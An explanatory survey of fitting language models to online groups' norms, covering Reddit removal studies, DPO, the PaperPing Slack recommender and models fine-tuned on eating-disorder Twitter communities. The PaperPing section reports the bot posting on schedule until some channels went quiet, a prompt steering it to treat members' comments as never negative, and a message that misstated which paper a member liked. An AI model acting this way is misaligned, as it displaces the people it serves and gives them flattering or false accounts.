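# Aligning language models to group norms from online chat history

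## Group norms and the traces they leave in chat records

A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write replies in a conversation. Companies usually train these models to follow one general standard of helpful, polite conduct, but online groups differ a good deal in what they consider good conduct, and few write all of it down. Some researchers have therefore used groups' own chat records to fit models to them, reasoning that past messages and the reactions to them contain information about what members will accept.

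The right reply to a message like "I failed the exam" depends on the group. Among college friends, it may be a joke. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) describe such a group in *SCENE*, a test of how well models read group chats. In that group, someone who responds to all bad news with public sympathy comes across as awkward. In a peer-support forum, the same joke would be cruel, and members would expect a few sentences of comfort. In a course channel with two hundred students, a heart emoji may be enough and a paragraph of consolation may be too much. A model that always sends a kind written reply will therefore follow the norm only in the forum.

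### What members do, approve of and enforce

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as the informal rules by which a group sorts conduct into what is fitting, permitted, required or forbidden. A group norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour that members uphold by approving and disapproving. It differs from a descriptive regularity, which is whatever members usually do, whether or not anyone requires it. The same encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everybody does, but not because others expect it. An enforced norm is one that members punish each other for breaking. The punishment, or sanction, can be any reaction that leaves the violator worse off, from open criticism to being ignored.

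People easily confuse what a group approves of with what its members do, because the two often coincide. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated them in a hospital car park. They left a handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car and watched whether 139 returning visitors dropped it on the ground. When the researchers had cleaned the floor beforehand, 11% littered; when they had covered it with rubbish, 41% did. Among visitors who had also just seen a stranger drop a handbill, 6% littered on the clean floor and 54% on the dirty one. Disapproval of littering was widespread in the society throughout, so anyone who inferred from the dirty floor that people approved of littering would have been wrong.

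Someone reading a chat record can also miss a norm that exists. *Social Norms* cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a people in famine whose hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. The sharing norm shaped what they did, yet a log of shared meals would have been nearly empty. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains such cases in terms of expectations. People follow a norm when they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to, and may punish them if they don't. A chat record contains the behaviour that these expectations helped to produce, but not the expectations themselves.

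Enforcement also does not always reflect approval, since a few people with the power to punish may uphold a standard that most members dislike. A model that treats every regularity as a norm will copy habits that nobody requires. It may also end up serving the moderators rather than the group if it treats every punishment as the group's will.

### What a chat record holds

Most of any chat record is message text, which is good evidence of what members usually do, such as how long their messages are, whether they swear, and how they greet each other. Text alone is poor evidence of what the group approves of. Judging approval requires social signals, which are recorded reactions or interactions that give evidence of the group's preferences.

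Replies show that people engaged with a message, but forty replies may all be objections, so they have to be read. Emoji and likes look easier to count, but *Please Like This Paper* (2021) argues that a like is best understood as a gesture of acknowledgement, which is weaker than a judgement of the content. *One Click, Many Meanings* (2016), which drew on focus groups with 25 people and interviews with 26, found both sincere and ironic uses, and that a click may reflect the relationship between two people as much as the post. The irony is easy to overstate, since respondents in *Assessing the cognitive and communicative properties of Facebook Reactions and Likes*, a survey of 255 people aged 18 to 24, rated likes and every Facebook reaction except Angry as more literal than not.

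A vote total combines the judgements of many people, so it is steadier than a single emoji reaction, but it doesn't show why people voted as they did. A comment may have 900 upvotes because it was right, because it was funny, or because its author posted it early in a popular thread. The total also leaves out members who didn't vote, and counting more votes doesn't correct for their absence.

A removal is the most direct trace of an enforced norm. One moderator or one automatic filter usually carries it out, often without explanation.

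Silence is the hardest response to interpret. Hayes, Wesselmann and Carr (2018), in *When Nobody “Likes” You*, studied how people feel ostracised when their posts draw no one-click feedback, and Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, count silence and withdrawal among the ordinary ways groups punish a breach. Silence gives the offender almost no information about which rule they broke. Often it isn't a sanction at all, as when someone posts at three in the morning and few members are awake to reply. Acceptance signals are similarly ambiguous. These are evidence that a community let a message stand or engaged with it, without anyone having rated it. A message can stand because members were content with it or because no moderator saw it.

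### Removed comments on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site made up of user-run communities, called subreddits, with volunteer moderators. Many subreddits post rules, but about half post none. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) studied 100,000 subreddits to describe their rules in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*. In *The Internet’s Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) looked for unwritten rules in what moderators removed.

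The text of removed comments was hard to get because when a moderator removes a comment, Reddit keeps only an identification number and a "removed" marker. So the team copied comments as people posted them, from May 2016 to March 2017, and checked 24 hours later which ones moderators had removed. They excluded comments that users had deleted themselves, which carry a different marker. This yielded 4,605,947 removed comments. The team then discarded 1,051,623 replies to removed comments, because moderators often remove a whole branch along with the offending comment, and 101,502 notices written by AutoModerator, Reddit's rule-based moderation bot. They also dropped non-English subreddits and those with fewer than 5,000 removals, which left 2,831,664 comments from 100 subreddits.

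For each subreddit, they then trained a classifier, a program that predicts whether the moderators there would remove a given comment. They trained it on comments removed from that subreddit and an equal number still up after a day. The classifiers averaged 71.4% on F1, which made them useful but far from reliable. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed with the share of removed comments that the classifier caught. Next, the team ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment to predict whether the moderators of one subreddit would have removed what those of another did. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree, sorted the comments behind that agreement into topics, and had three annotators read ten comments per topic and name the norm.

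| Level | Reach | Norms found | What moderators remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | Nearly all 100 subreddits | 8 | Personal attacks; racist and homophobic slurs; abuse of moderators |
| Meso | A cluster of subreddits with similar moderation | 21 | Comments that only say thanks; personal anecdotes; attempts at jokes |
| Micro | A single subreddit | 15 | High-school science theories on r/askscience; Wikipedia links as sources on r/AskReddit |

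Macro norms are the most widely shared. A comment counted as violating one only if at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted its removal. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) gives the cut-off as 85 and lists essentially the same eight norms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) notes that some subreddits expressly permit vulgar or sexual comments that break a macro norm.

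The finer levels need more caution. The annotators saw comments without the surrounding conversation and could not name a norm for 32 of 100 topics. Some of the names they chose, such as "excessive hedging" in a cluster that includes both r/nfl and r/depression, could easily be artefacts of noisy classifiers and of reading only ten comments out of context. The ban on comments that only say thanks looks odd but is more believable, because such comments are noise to everyone except the person thanked. There is good evidence that moderators enforce a norm against criticising moderators, but removals do not show whether ordinary members approve of it.

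The study also explains why an ordinary archive is misleading. Someone who downloads a subreddit's history a year later gets only the comments that were left up, with blanks where the others were. A model can learn typical conduct from these comments but not the limits of acceptable conduct, because every comment that was removed for crossing them is missing. Jokes are scarce in the archive of a strictly moderated history forum, for example, but they would be just as scarce if nobody there had ever wanted to joke. Similarly, if a subreddit removes comments that only say thanks, its archive contains no examples of thank-yous being penalized, so a model that is polite by default would keep posting them.

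Collecting removed comments doesn't capture every norm. Chandrasekharan and colleagues point to "passive norms", standards that nobody has yet broken in a given subreddit, so moderators have never had to enforce them. Moderators also miss some violations, so some of the "acceptable" comments in the training data were breaches that no one had caught.

### Four routes from record to behaviour

Retrieval is the lightest way to use a record. The developer stores the group's past messages, and when a new one arrives, the system finds the most similar old ones and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The system measures similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. The Reddit classifiers used a simple version that represented each word or short run of words with 200 numbers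 and averaged these lists over the comment. Given "I failed the exam", a retrieval system would find earlier bad news and the answers that followed it. Retrieval doesn't change the model, so deleting an old message from the store also ends its influence.

Fine-tuning a model on a group's posts makes it more likely to write what members wrote. The model picks up descriptive regularities of every kind, including behavior that members tolerate or regret. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the general problem with imitation by noting that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

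Training on preference pairs uses the group's reactions to messages. A preference pair is two replies to the same prompt, one of them marked as preferred. A reply can be marked as preferred because it got better votes or because the other was removed.

The remaining route is for the model to infer what the group wants during the conversation. It uses the transcript so far, including how people respond to its own messages. Wynn and colleagues favour this because norms shift too fast, and differ too much between groups, for a model to rely on what it learned in training. This approach needs no stored history, but the model may have only a few dozen messages to go on, and the whole group sees its mistakes.

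All of these require someone to check whether the replies now fit the group. Asking members is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. Jacniacki and Bilski, who used one, warn that it may favour a model from its own family.

### Direct preference optimization

Older methods for learning from preference pairs had two stages. Developers trained a reward model to give each reply a score, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two. It keeps a standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that people prefer one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed that for a model which solves the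 second stage perfectly, a reply's score equals a simple function of the model's own probabilities plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtract the scores of two replies to the same prompt and that term cancels. No separate reward model is necessary, and training comes down to minimising one quantity, the loss:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log R(y_w)-\beta\log R(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad R(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

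- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the other one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to reply $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training. The ratio $R(y)$ is therefore the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of reply $y$.
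- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer picks. A large value holds the model close to the reference; a small one lets it move further.

Let $x$ be the failed exam in the friends' chat, $y_w$ a joke and $y_l$ a condolence. Suppose the reference model gives the joke a probability of 0.02 and the condolence 0.08, and set $\beta$ to 0.5. (Whole replies have far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on the ratios.) Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. Since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the joke's probability to 0.04 and halves the condolence's to 0.04. The logarithms become 0.693 and −0.693, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.693, $\sigma$ of that is 0.667,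 and the loss falls to 0.405. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly, relative to the reference, affect the training update more than pairs it already orders correctly.

In *Lecture 6* of a course on training models from feedback, Lambert warns that DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two replies. If the probabilities of the joke and the condolence both fall to 0.01, the loss is again exactly 0.405. Both replies are now less likely, and the lost probability has gone to other replies that nobody in the group has judged. Lambert regards DPO as a path to a solid model rather than the best one, and says that most large laboratories have the engineering resources for stronger methods. DPO's simplicity still suits a small team with one community's data.

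Pairs from a chat record also differ from those in Rafailov and colleagues' standard procedure, in which the model writes both replies and human labellers compare them side by side. In a chat record, community members wrote the replies, in a style to which the reference model may assign low probability. For pairs from an outside source, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred replies. This narrows the mismatch but does not correct wrong preference labels. If a comment lost on votes only because its author posted it late, DPO will still train the model away from its wording.

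## PaperPing: an agent that learns from research groups' Slack channels

Many research groups have a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, where members post links to papers they think the others should read. The channel becomes a record of what the group reads and which papers drew a response. *Social-RAG* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes PaperPing, a bot that retrieves information from such records to pick papers for a group and explain each pick. PaperPing ran for months in channels where people were doing their ordinary work, whereas many earlier attempts to fit an agent to a group were tested only in the laboratory or relied on a hidden person playing the agent.

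### The four steps of Social-RAG

The "RAG" in Social-RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual term for the retrieval route. Developers mostly use it to give a model facts from an encyclopedia or a company's documents. Social-RAG gives the model facts about the group, such as who liked which paper.

The system first collects the group's history and builds an index. Wang and colleagues found that pasting snippets of raw conversation into the prompt worked poorly, so their system extracts the things people talk about, which for PaperPing are papers. It links each one to the messages that mention it, the reactions to those messages and the names of the people involved.

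In the second step, once the agent has something to suggest, it searches the index for social signals that connect the suggestion to the group, such as an old thread on a similar topic. In the third step, a language model turns the most relevant signals into a short message. The agent posts the message, and in the fourth step it adds any replies and emoji to the index, as it does for anyone else's post.

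Social-RAG relies on gestures that members already make in view of the rest of the group. The alternative, asking members what they want, takes effort before the agent has been of any use to them, and frequent polls disrupt the conversation.

### What researchers wanted from a paper bot

Before settling the design, the team interviewed 13 researchers who regularly discussed work in group chats. The researchers already did by hand much of what the bot would later do. They tagged colleagues who might care about a paper, connected it to earlier conversations, and checked how the group had received previous papers before posting another. Some found writing an explanation too much work. Others hadn't read the whole paper and worried about summarising it wrongly, and some junior researchers were afraid of taking up space with papers the group might find irrelevant.

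The team also surveyed 26 people from two research channels about message style. Nearly all preferred a neutral tone (24) and simple formatting (25), while only four supported promotional language and two supported humour. Opinion on emoji was more divided, with 60% of undergraduates and 43% of those at PhD level in favour. The finished bot departs a little from these answers, since it is prompted to use a friendly tone and to congratulate channel members on their own papers.

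### One recommendation from start to finish

PaperPing first scans a channel for links to academic papers. It computes an embedding for each paper and stores it with the messages that mention the paper, who posted them and when, the comments underneath, and the emoji. The designers had sorted the emoji in advance into positive and negative. PaperPing also uses Semantic Scholar, a search service for academic literature, to add each paper's authors, their institutions, the place of publication, the papers it cites and the papers that cite it. Members can also link their own publication records.

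To find new papers, PaperPing sends Semantic Scholar's recommender the channel's recent papers that received a positive emoji or at least one comment. Any comment counts as interest at this stage, so even a paper that three members harshly criticized would bring in more papers like it.

The recommender returns a candidate, and PaperPing checks it against nine rules in three groups. If many rules apply, it ranks the results and keeps a few.

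| Signals about | What PaperPing looks for | What members may see |
|---|---|---|
| The new paper | An author who belongs to the channel or whose work members recently discussed; a shared institution; a familiar journal or conference | Congratulations to a member who co-wrote it |
| An earlier paper in the channel | Citations, shared authors or similar content; members' responses to the earlier paper | A link to the old thread |
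| A particular member | Similarity to papers the member liked, shared, wrote or cited | An @-mention, with a reason |

Wang and colleagues give an example, with invented social details, for a paper on EvalLM, a tool that tests prompts against criteria the user has chosen. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote the text through a chain of four prompts. The first prompt was for a summary of under 350 characters that congratulated one author and mentioned another. The second was for an explanation of how EvalLM relates to *Herding AI Cats*, an earlier paper about designing a chatbot, and included the sentences in which the EvalLM paper cites it. The third was for a comparison with *Safer-Instruct*, a paper that one member had liked, and the model could answer "NONE" if the two had nothing in common. For the last prompt, the model had to combine the remaining material, cut it to 386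 characters and put up to three key phrases in bold, without dropping anyone's name or making a tentative claim sound confident.

The printed result misidentifies the paper the member had liked. The input to the last prompt lists it as *Safer-Instruct*, but the final message replaces it with EvalLM, the paper the bot is introducing, and describes EvalLM as being about *Safer-Instruct*'s subject. The researchers may have introduced the error when they anonymised the example. Still, this kind of error is to be expected when a final prompt condenses and rewrites the output of earlier ones, and in a real channel it would give the whole group false information about a colleague.

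When the second prompt passes on members' comments about an earlier paper, it tells the model that their thoughts "would not be negative" and that the model must appreciate the person who shared the paper. This keeps the bot polite but discards criticism, which is often the most informative part of a research group's thread.

### Deployment in 18 channels

The team installed PaperPing in 18 Slack channels with more than 500 members in total. The channels included ones for labs, project teams, seminars and groups with a common interest, and had from 2 to over 200 members each. A volunteer in each channel chose whether the bot would post daily, every other day or weekly. If a channel had little history, the team first invited participants to share a few papers. PaperPing posted 832 recommendations during the study.

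Most of the evidence on quality comes from 28 paid members, whom the team recruited through social media and word of mouth. Each judged about five papers that the bot had posted in their channel, 136 in all. They rated 75.7% as relevant to the group and 59.6% as relevant to themselves. The first figure reflects individual members' opinions of what suits the group, which are weaker evidence than a judgment by the group itself. Two participants belonged to the same four channels, so only two people rated papers for those groups.

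The ratings also don't show how much the channel history improved the choice of papers. To measure this, the team would have needed to mix in papers chosen without the history, for example by a plain keyword search, and see whether members rated them lower.

The test compared four ways of presenting the same paper. The first was a plain summary of its content, and the second listed only the social signals, in a fixed template. The third put the template and the summary together. The fourth was PaperPing's own message, in which the language model combined the social signals and the summary in prose.

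The template without a summary did worst, and participants rated it below both combined versions on every question except conciseness, presumably because it's hard to care who might like a paper before knowing what it's about. Both combined versions were better than the plain summary at helping people judge a paper's relevance to the group, so the social signals helped. The template with a summary and the language model's prose showed no statistically significant difference. Some participants preferred the template because it felt more objective, and they complained that the model compressed too much or described connections so broadly that they applied to every paper in the field. These results suggest that most of the benefit came from looking up the right facts about the group, which a template could present about as well as a language model.

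Participants liked the bot overall. In the closing questionnaire, 88% agreed that it took little effort, 82% agreed that it found them papers they would otherwise have missed, and 75% wanted to keep it. Eleven of the 18 channels were still using it more than six months after the study ended. This is better evidence than the questionnaire because nobody was paying the participants by then, although leaving a bot installed takes no effort.

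### How much members responded

Only 25% of participants reported often engaging with PaperPing's posts, compared with 50% for papers that colleagues had shared. Participants said they would read a paper without further thought if a colleague who knew the project recommended it, but they still had to check the bot's recommendations. Some saw no point in replying to a bot that wouldn't answer. In one channel, members became more receptive to the bot after their advisor reacted to one of its posts. This helps engagement but makes the feedback less reliable, because PaperPing can't tell whether a student is interested in a paper or wants to agree with the advisor.

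Wang and colleagues' published activity logs suggest a wider gap between posting and response. Excluding one channel that dropped the bot early, PaperPing posted 826 papers and members shared another 185. Together, these papers drew 285 emoji and 41 comments, with 127 of the emoji coming from a single lab channel. In another lab channel, the bot posted 102 papers over 24 weeks, and the log shows three emoji and no comments. That left almost no feedback there for the fourth step of Social-RAG, which learns from reactions to the agent's own posts.

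PaperPing worked best in the lab channel with the 127 emoji, where members had shared 20 papers before the bot arrived and shared 89 afterwards, while the bot added 64. One member said that seeing its posts every two days reminded people to contribute. Elsewhere, the bot turned channels into feeds that people checked but seldom discussed. Several of those channels were new or long inactive, and PaperPing didn't create a habit of discussion in them.

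The group that gave up on the bot after about a week had by far the busiest channel. Its members had already shared 233 papers and written 183 comments on them, so the bot had more to learn from there than in any other channel. The group may have had little need for the bot because its members already recommended papers to each other so readily.

### Where the signals misled it

PaperPing treats a thumbs-up as a sign that someone wants more papers of that kind. In at least one channel it meant only that the person had seen the post, as a Facebook like sometimes does. The designers had fixed each emoji's meaning after their interviews, so the bot couldn't learn how a particular channel used it. The language model made this worse when it put reactions into words. Some participants found its interpretations awkward or wrong, and would have preferred to see the emoji and interpret it themselves.

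Active members had more influence than quiet ones because they supplied most of the links and reactions. One participant said the bot "overfits" to certain people. Another felt uncomfortable sharing papers outside the group's main focus, which in practice meant the focus of its active members. If people with unusual interests share less, the index contains less about them, the bot posts fewer papers they care about, and the channel seems even less suited to their work.

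Members also complained that the recommendations changed too little over time, and some opened a new channel just so the bot would stop drawing on old interests. The cause is unclear because *Social-RAG* describes the recommender's input in one place as recent papers and in another as everything ever shared in the channel. A developer could reduce a paper's weight as it ages, but no single rate would suit both a project team that changes direction in a week and a reading group that keeps the same interests for years.

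In quiet channels, PaperPing missed interests that the group had never mentioned. A member of one large lab said that their group had many of these.

The most serious failure was that the bot sometimes crowded out conversation between people. It posted on a fixed schedule regardless of what was going on, and in two channels where conversation was already fragile, its posts overwhelmed members, who disengaged and abandoned the channel. Several channels in the logs went quiet. In one common-interest group, members had shared 12 papers and left 22 emoji before the bot arrived. Over the next 22 weeks the bot posted 25 papers, and the log shows no papers or emoji from members, even though the group had cut the bot's schedule from every other day to weekly. This doesn't prove that PaperPing silenced them, because the logs leave out papers shared through social media links and there were no comparison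 channels to show which groups would have gone quiet anyway. But displacing human activity is a particular problem for a bot that learns from it, because the bot loses its source of information.

### The group's interests and the member's

The gap between 75.7% and 59.6% is to be expected in a group whose members work on different things, because a paper can suit the lab but be useless to most of its members. One participant couldn't relate even to most of the papers their labmates shared.

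Naming individuals helped some readers judge a paper's relevance. One said a glance at the tagged names was enough to tell whether a paper mattered to them or only to the wider group. Other readers didn't find the names helpful because they didn't know how a colleague's taste related to their own. New channel members got little from links to discussions they had missed.

Wang and colleagues consider two remedies. A system could use an average of members' preferences, which would require deciding how to average them, or it could start with an explanation for everyone and add detail for particular people. They warn that such tailoring may erode common ground, the knowledge that members share and know they share. Several participants liked learning from PaperPing what interested their colleagues, and they would lose that if everyone received a private version.

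### What PaperPing learned and what its designers decided

Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of social grounding, based on how closely an agent's output depends on the people it addresses. With no grounding, every group gets the same message. Category-level grounding applies rules for a type of group; project teams in the study, for example, wanted every closely related paper, while reading groups preferred variety. Group-level grounding uses the history of one particular group, and individual-level grounding adapts to single members, for example by tagging them. Higher levels can fit the audience better but need more information, and an agent that singles people out also has to handle power differences between them.

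PaperPing chooses papers at the group level and writes its explanations at both the group and the individual level. The designers set the tone, the length and how it would interpret emoji in advance, based on what researchers in general had told them, so its posts would have had the same style however much a lab joked. A volunteer picked the schedule from three options. One participant praised the bot as an invited guest that adapted to the group's norms, but much of that fit probably came from the designers knowing how researchers like to receive a paper.

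PaperPing mainly inferred topics from the chat record. The links show what members usually share, and the reactions give some evidence of what they like, but neither amounts to a group norm. PaperPing records negative emoji, but its workflow has no step for determining whether a cold response meant that the paper was dull, that the post was too long or that the bot had interrupted something. *Social-RAG* presents the method as a way to fit an agent to a group's "interests and norms", and the deployment supports the claim about interests much better than the claim about norms. The paper's proposals for later work include adapting tone and timing to each group and learning what emoji mean there.

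A privacy choice also limited what PaperPing could learn, since it had access to members' interactions only on messages that shared a research paper. That seems a sensible limit for a bot that recommends papers, but an agent meant to learn how a group treats its members would need the excluded messages, such as greetings, arguments and complaints.

### Whether Slack still permits such an index

PaperPing reads and posts messages through Slack's API, the interface that Slack provides for outside software. The API terms (Slack, 2022) required developers to disclose how they stored and used data, but did not prohibit keeping an index of messages. Slack then tightened its rules in stages. In December 2024, it made explicit in its developer policy that apps may not use the data they collect to train a language model (Slack, 2024). That change alone would not affect PaperPing, which puts data into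 prompts and does not train a model.

The larger change came on 29 May 2025, when Slack, which Salesforce owns, tightened its limits on how third-party apps store, use and share data. According to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025), the new terms applied to new apps from that day and to existing ones from 30 June. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) summarises them as a ban on bulk export, on persistent copies, archives and indexes, and on using the data in language models. The ban on indexes is relevant to Social-RAG, whose first step is to build a persistent index.

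Slack also limited how fast some apps can read message history. Under Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), a newly installed commercial app that has not passed review for Slack's app store can fetch 15 messages per request and make one request a minute. An app that a customer builds for its own use can still fetch 1,000 messages per request, at least 50 times a minute. Reading a channel with 50,000 messages would take the commercial app more than two days and the customer's own app about one minute.

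Whether PaperPing would be legal today therefore depends largely on who runs it. A lab that wrote its own version for its own workspace would keep the fast access. National Law Review read the terms as forcing customers to redesign even internal language-model projects that rely on large Slack archives, but two months later Slack (2025) stated that its section on distribution beyond one's own organisation had only ever applied to third-party apps, not custom internal ones. So an internal index looks defensible, though a careful lab would check the other clauses too. The original arrangement, in which one university team ran the bot for groups it had recruited through social media, looks much harder to justify. The bot was not a commercial product, so the lower speed limit might not apply, but it was still an outside app that kept a lasting index of other people's conversations.

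Slack says it made the change because bulk copies can expose sensitive information and undermine controls such as membership of private channels. The concern has some merit, since a copy on someone else's server remains after the original message is deleted unless the developer deletes it too. National Law Review also reports a widespread suspicion in the industry that Slack wants the data for its own AI products, and both explanations may be true. The publication quotes the search company Glean objecting that the terms lock customers' data inside Slack.

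Slack instead offers live search. Its Real-time Search API, released in February 2026 with a connection designed for AI agents (Slack, 2026), lets an app look up messages when it needs them. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* forbids apps from storing or copying the results, training on them, or collecting data unrelated to a user's query. An app using ordinary bot credentials must also present a token that it receives when someone messages or mentions it. These rules don't suit a bot that posts every other morning without being asked. Such a bot could answer a member who asked what the group had read about a topic, but it could not keep the stored embeddings and reactions that PaperPing uses to work out unprompted what the group might want next.

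### How newer assistants use channel history

Slack's own assistant also works by retrieval. Slack says its AI features find relevant messages at the time of each request and pass them to a language model that doesn't retain them afterwards. Its emoji suggestions come from a different kind of model, and Slack describes most models of that kind as global, meaning they are trained on combined data from many customers. If the emoji model is one of those, it will favour whatever is common across companies, even though the meaning of a thumbs-up varied between PaperPing's channels.

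Outside agents now have similar access. Slack advertises live conversation data as a "goldmine" of project discussions, team knowledge and business decisions. The AI Economy (2026) treats both the new search tools and the earlier ban on permanent copies as ways to keep customers' data from other companies. In a typical use from the documentation, someone asks where a conversation with Jason about reporting left off. The system finds two Jasons, asks which one is meant, retrieves the thread and summarises what the two people agreed. In this example, the system uses the history to find out what happened, not to learn how the team likes to be addressed.

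Slack Code, released in August 2026, brings coding agents such as Claude Code and Devin into shared channels. Nuñez (2026) reports in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* that people had mostly worked with such agents one-on-one, out of their colleagues' sight, and that the product lets a whole team watch and steer the work. Constantin (2026), in *Slack Code puts Claude and ChatGPT in the same channel*, also describes people and agents writing and reviewing code together. Such shared channels will produce a lot of evidence about how groups want agents to behave, because colleagues will correct the agents in public. Using that evidence would require something like Social-RAG's fourth step.

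*InsightToast* (2026) cites Social-RAG as a precedent and applies unprompted retrieval to live meetings. Its assistant follows the conversation, detects gaps in what people know and shows relevant information at the edge of the screen, drawing on a store of knowledge about the meeting's subject. The description of the assistant doesn't mention PaperPing's more unusual idea, an index of who responded to what.

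## Models fine-tuned on the posts of eating-disorder communities

PaperPing left its language model unchanged. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned one model for each of six Twitter communities concerned with dieting and body image, including one that promotes eating disorders. They wanted models that researchers could question in place of the members, because they considered screening the members themselves impractical and possibly unethical. A model suits this purpose if it writes what members write, even when that is harmful.

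### Turning posts into training data

The method grew out of the team's earlier work, *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024). The team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o batches of 50 comments on one topic from each of several subreddits. GPT-4o wrote questions that the subreddits would answer differently, along with each subreddit's answer, and the team fine-tuned smaller models on these questions and answers. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had also written.

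A Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned for r/EDAnonymous, a subreddit about eating disorders, agreed with GPT-4o's answers 72% of the time. Without fine-tuning, the same model agreed 65% of the time when the researchers only named the subreddit in the prompt. On topics absent from the training data, the figures were 56% and 50%. GPT-4o wrote both the training material and the test, so these scores partly measure how well a small model learned GPT-4o's reading of the subreddit, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they may be too high.

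Chu and colleagues trained directly on members' own posts. They collected 2.6 million tweets that 557,000 users posted between October 2022 and March 2023, searching for terms such as "ketodiet", "bodypositivity" and "proana" (short for pro-anorexia). They linked users who retweeted each other, used an algorithm to find dense clusters, and grouped the largest clusters into six communities by theme. Members of the Pro-ED community share tips and images that encourage extreme thinness, and members of the Anti-ED community attack them for it.

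The team removed replies and retweets, and stripped links, mentions, hashtags and emoji from the original tweets. They took up to 10,000 tweets from each community, choosing the most predictable ones according to a language model trained on English tweets. This filter removes garbled text, but it probably also removes some of the coded slang that such communities use to avoid moderators. It may also have removed most of the tweets from two of the four Pro-ED clusters, because their members write in Spanish and Portuguese.

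The team used each remaining tweet, word for word, as the response in a training example, with one of 20 stock instructions, such as "What would you tweet?" They mixed in 52,000 general examples so that the models would still follow other instructions. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3, Meta's openly available model, for each community.

Chu and colleagues used retweets only to decide who belonged to which community. In training, a tweet that a hundred members had shared counted as much as one that everyone had ignored. The models therefore learned what members typically post, with no evidence of which posts other members disapproved of. Because replies were removed, the models also saw no examples of how members treat each other, such as how they answer someone who wants to recover.

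### How closely the models matched their communities

To test the models, the team had each one write 400 tweets on each of 27 topics. The baseline was Llama-3 without fine-tuning, given 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt and told to write like a member. These tweets were meant to be on the topic at hand, but hardly any such tweets were available because the topic words had mostly been in the hashtags that the team removed. The Pro-ED set had 20 tweets mentioning "thinspo" (inspiration to be thin) and none mentioning fasting. Chu and colleagues count this scarcity as a strength, since the fine-tuned models could not simply repeat what they had seen. But the baseline therefore worked mostly from random tweets, each cut off after about 20 words or word fragments, so its results are weak evidence of how well good retrieval would have done.

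To test authenticity, they trained a classifier to identify which of the six communities a tweet came from. It was right for 74% of real tweets, 75% of those from the fine-tuned models and 59% of those from the baseline. A caricature of a community's tweets would also be easy to classify. A second measure helps check for this by comparing the average and spread of the embeddings of real and generated tweets, with a distance of zero if both match. The fine-tuned models' tweets were between 0.37 and 0.54 from the real ones, depending on the community, and the baseline's were between 1.00 and 1.42. An annotator who knew these communities compared 300 pairs of generated tweets and judged the fine-tuned model's tweet the better match in 225.

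To measure emotional tone, the team used a program to score every tweet for eleven emotions, then compared the overall mix in the generated tweets with that in the real ones. The fine-tuned models were closer to the real mix for most of the communities. This is a loose test, since a model's tweets could have the right proportions of joy and fear but express joy about the wrong things.

Toxicity scores, which measure hostile language, also matched better for most communities. Anti-ED, whose members are angry at people who promote eating disorders, had the highest toxicity. A developer who filtered out toxic text would therefore remove these critics' posts first and keep politely worded fasting tips.

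Chu and colleagues measured harm separately from authenticity, defining it as promoting or glorifying unhealthy dieting and the objectification of bodies. Two experts labelled 360 tweets, a third of them real, a third from the fine-tuned models and a third from the baseline. Their agreement on whether a tweet was harmful was only fair, at 0.384 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they agreed on a type of harm for just 34 tweets. The team concludes that fine-tuning reproduced the community's mix of harms better than the baseline did. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for authenticity, because 34 tweets spread over three sources and three types of harm average fewer than four per combination.

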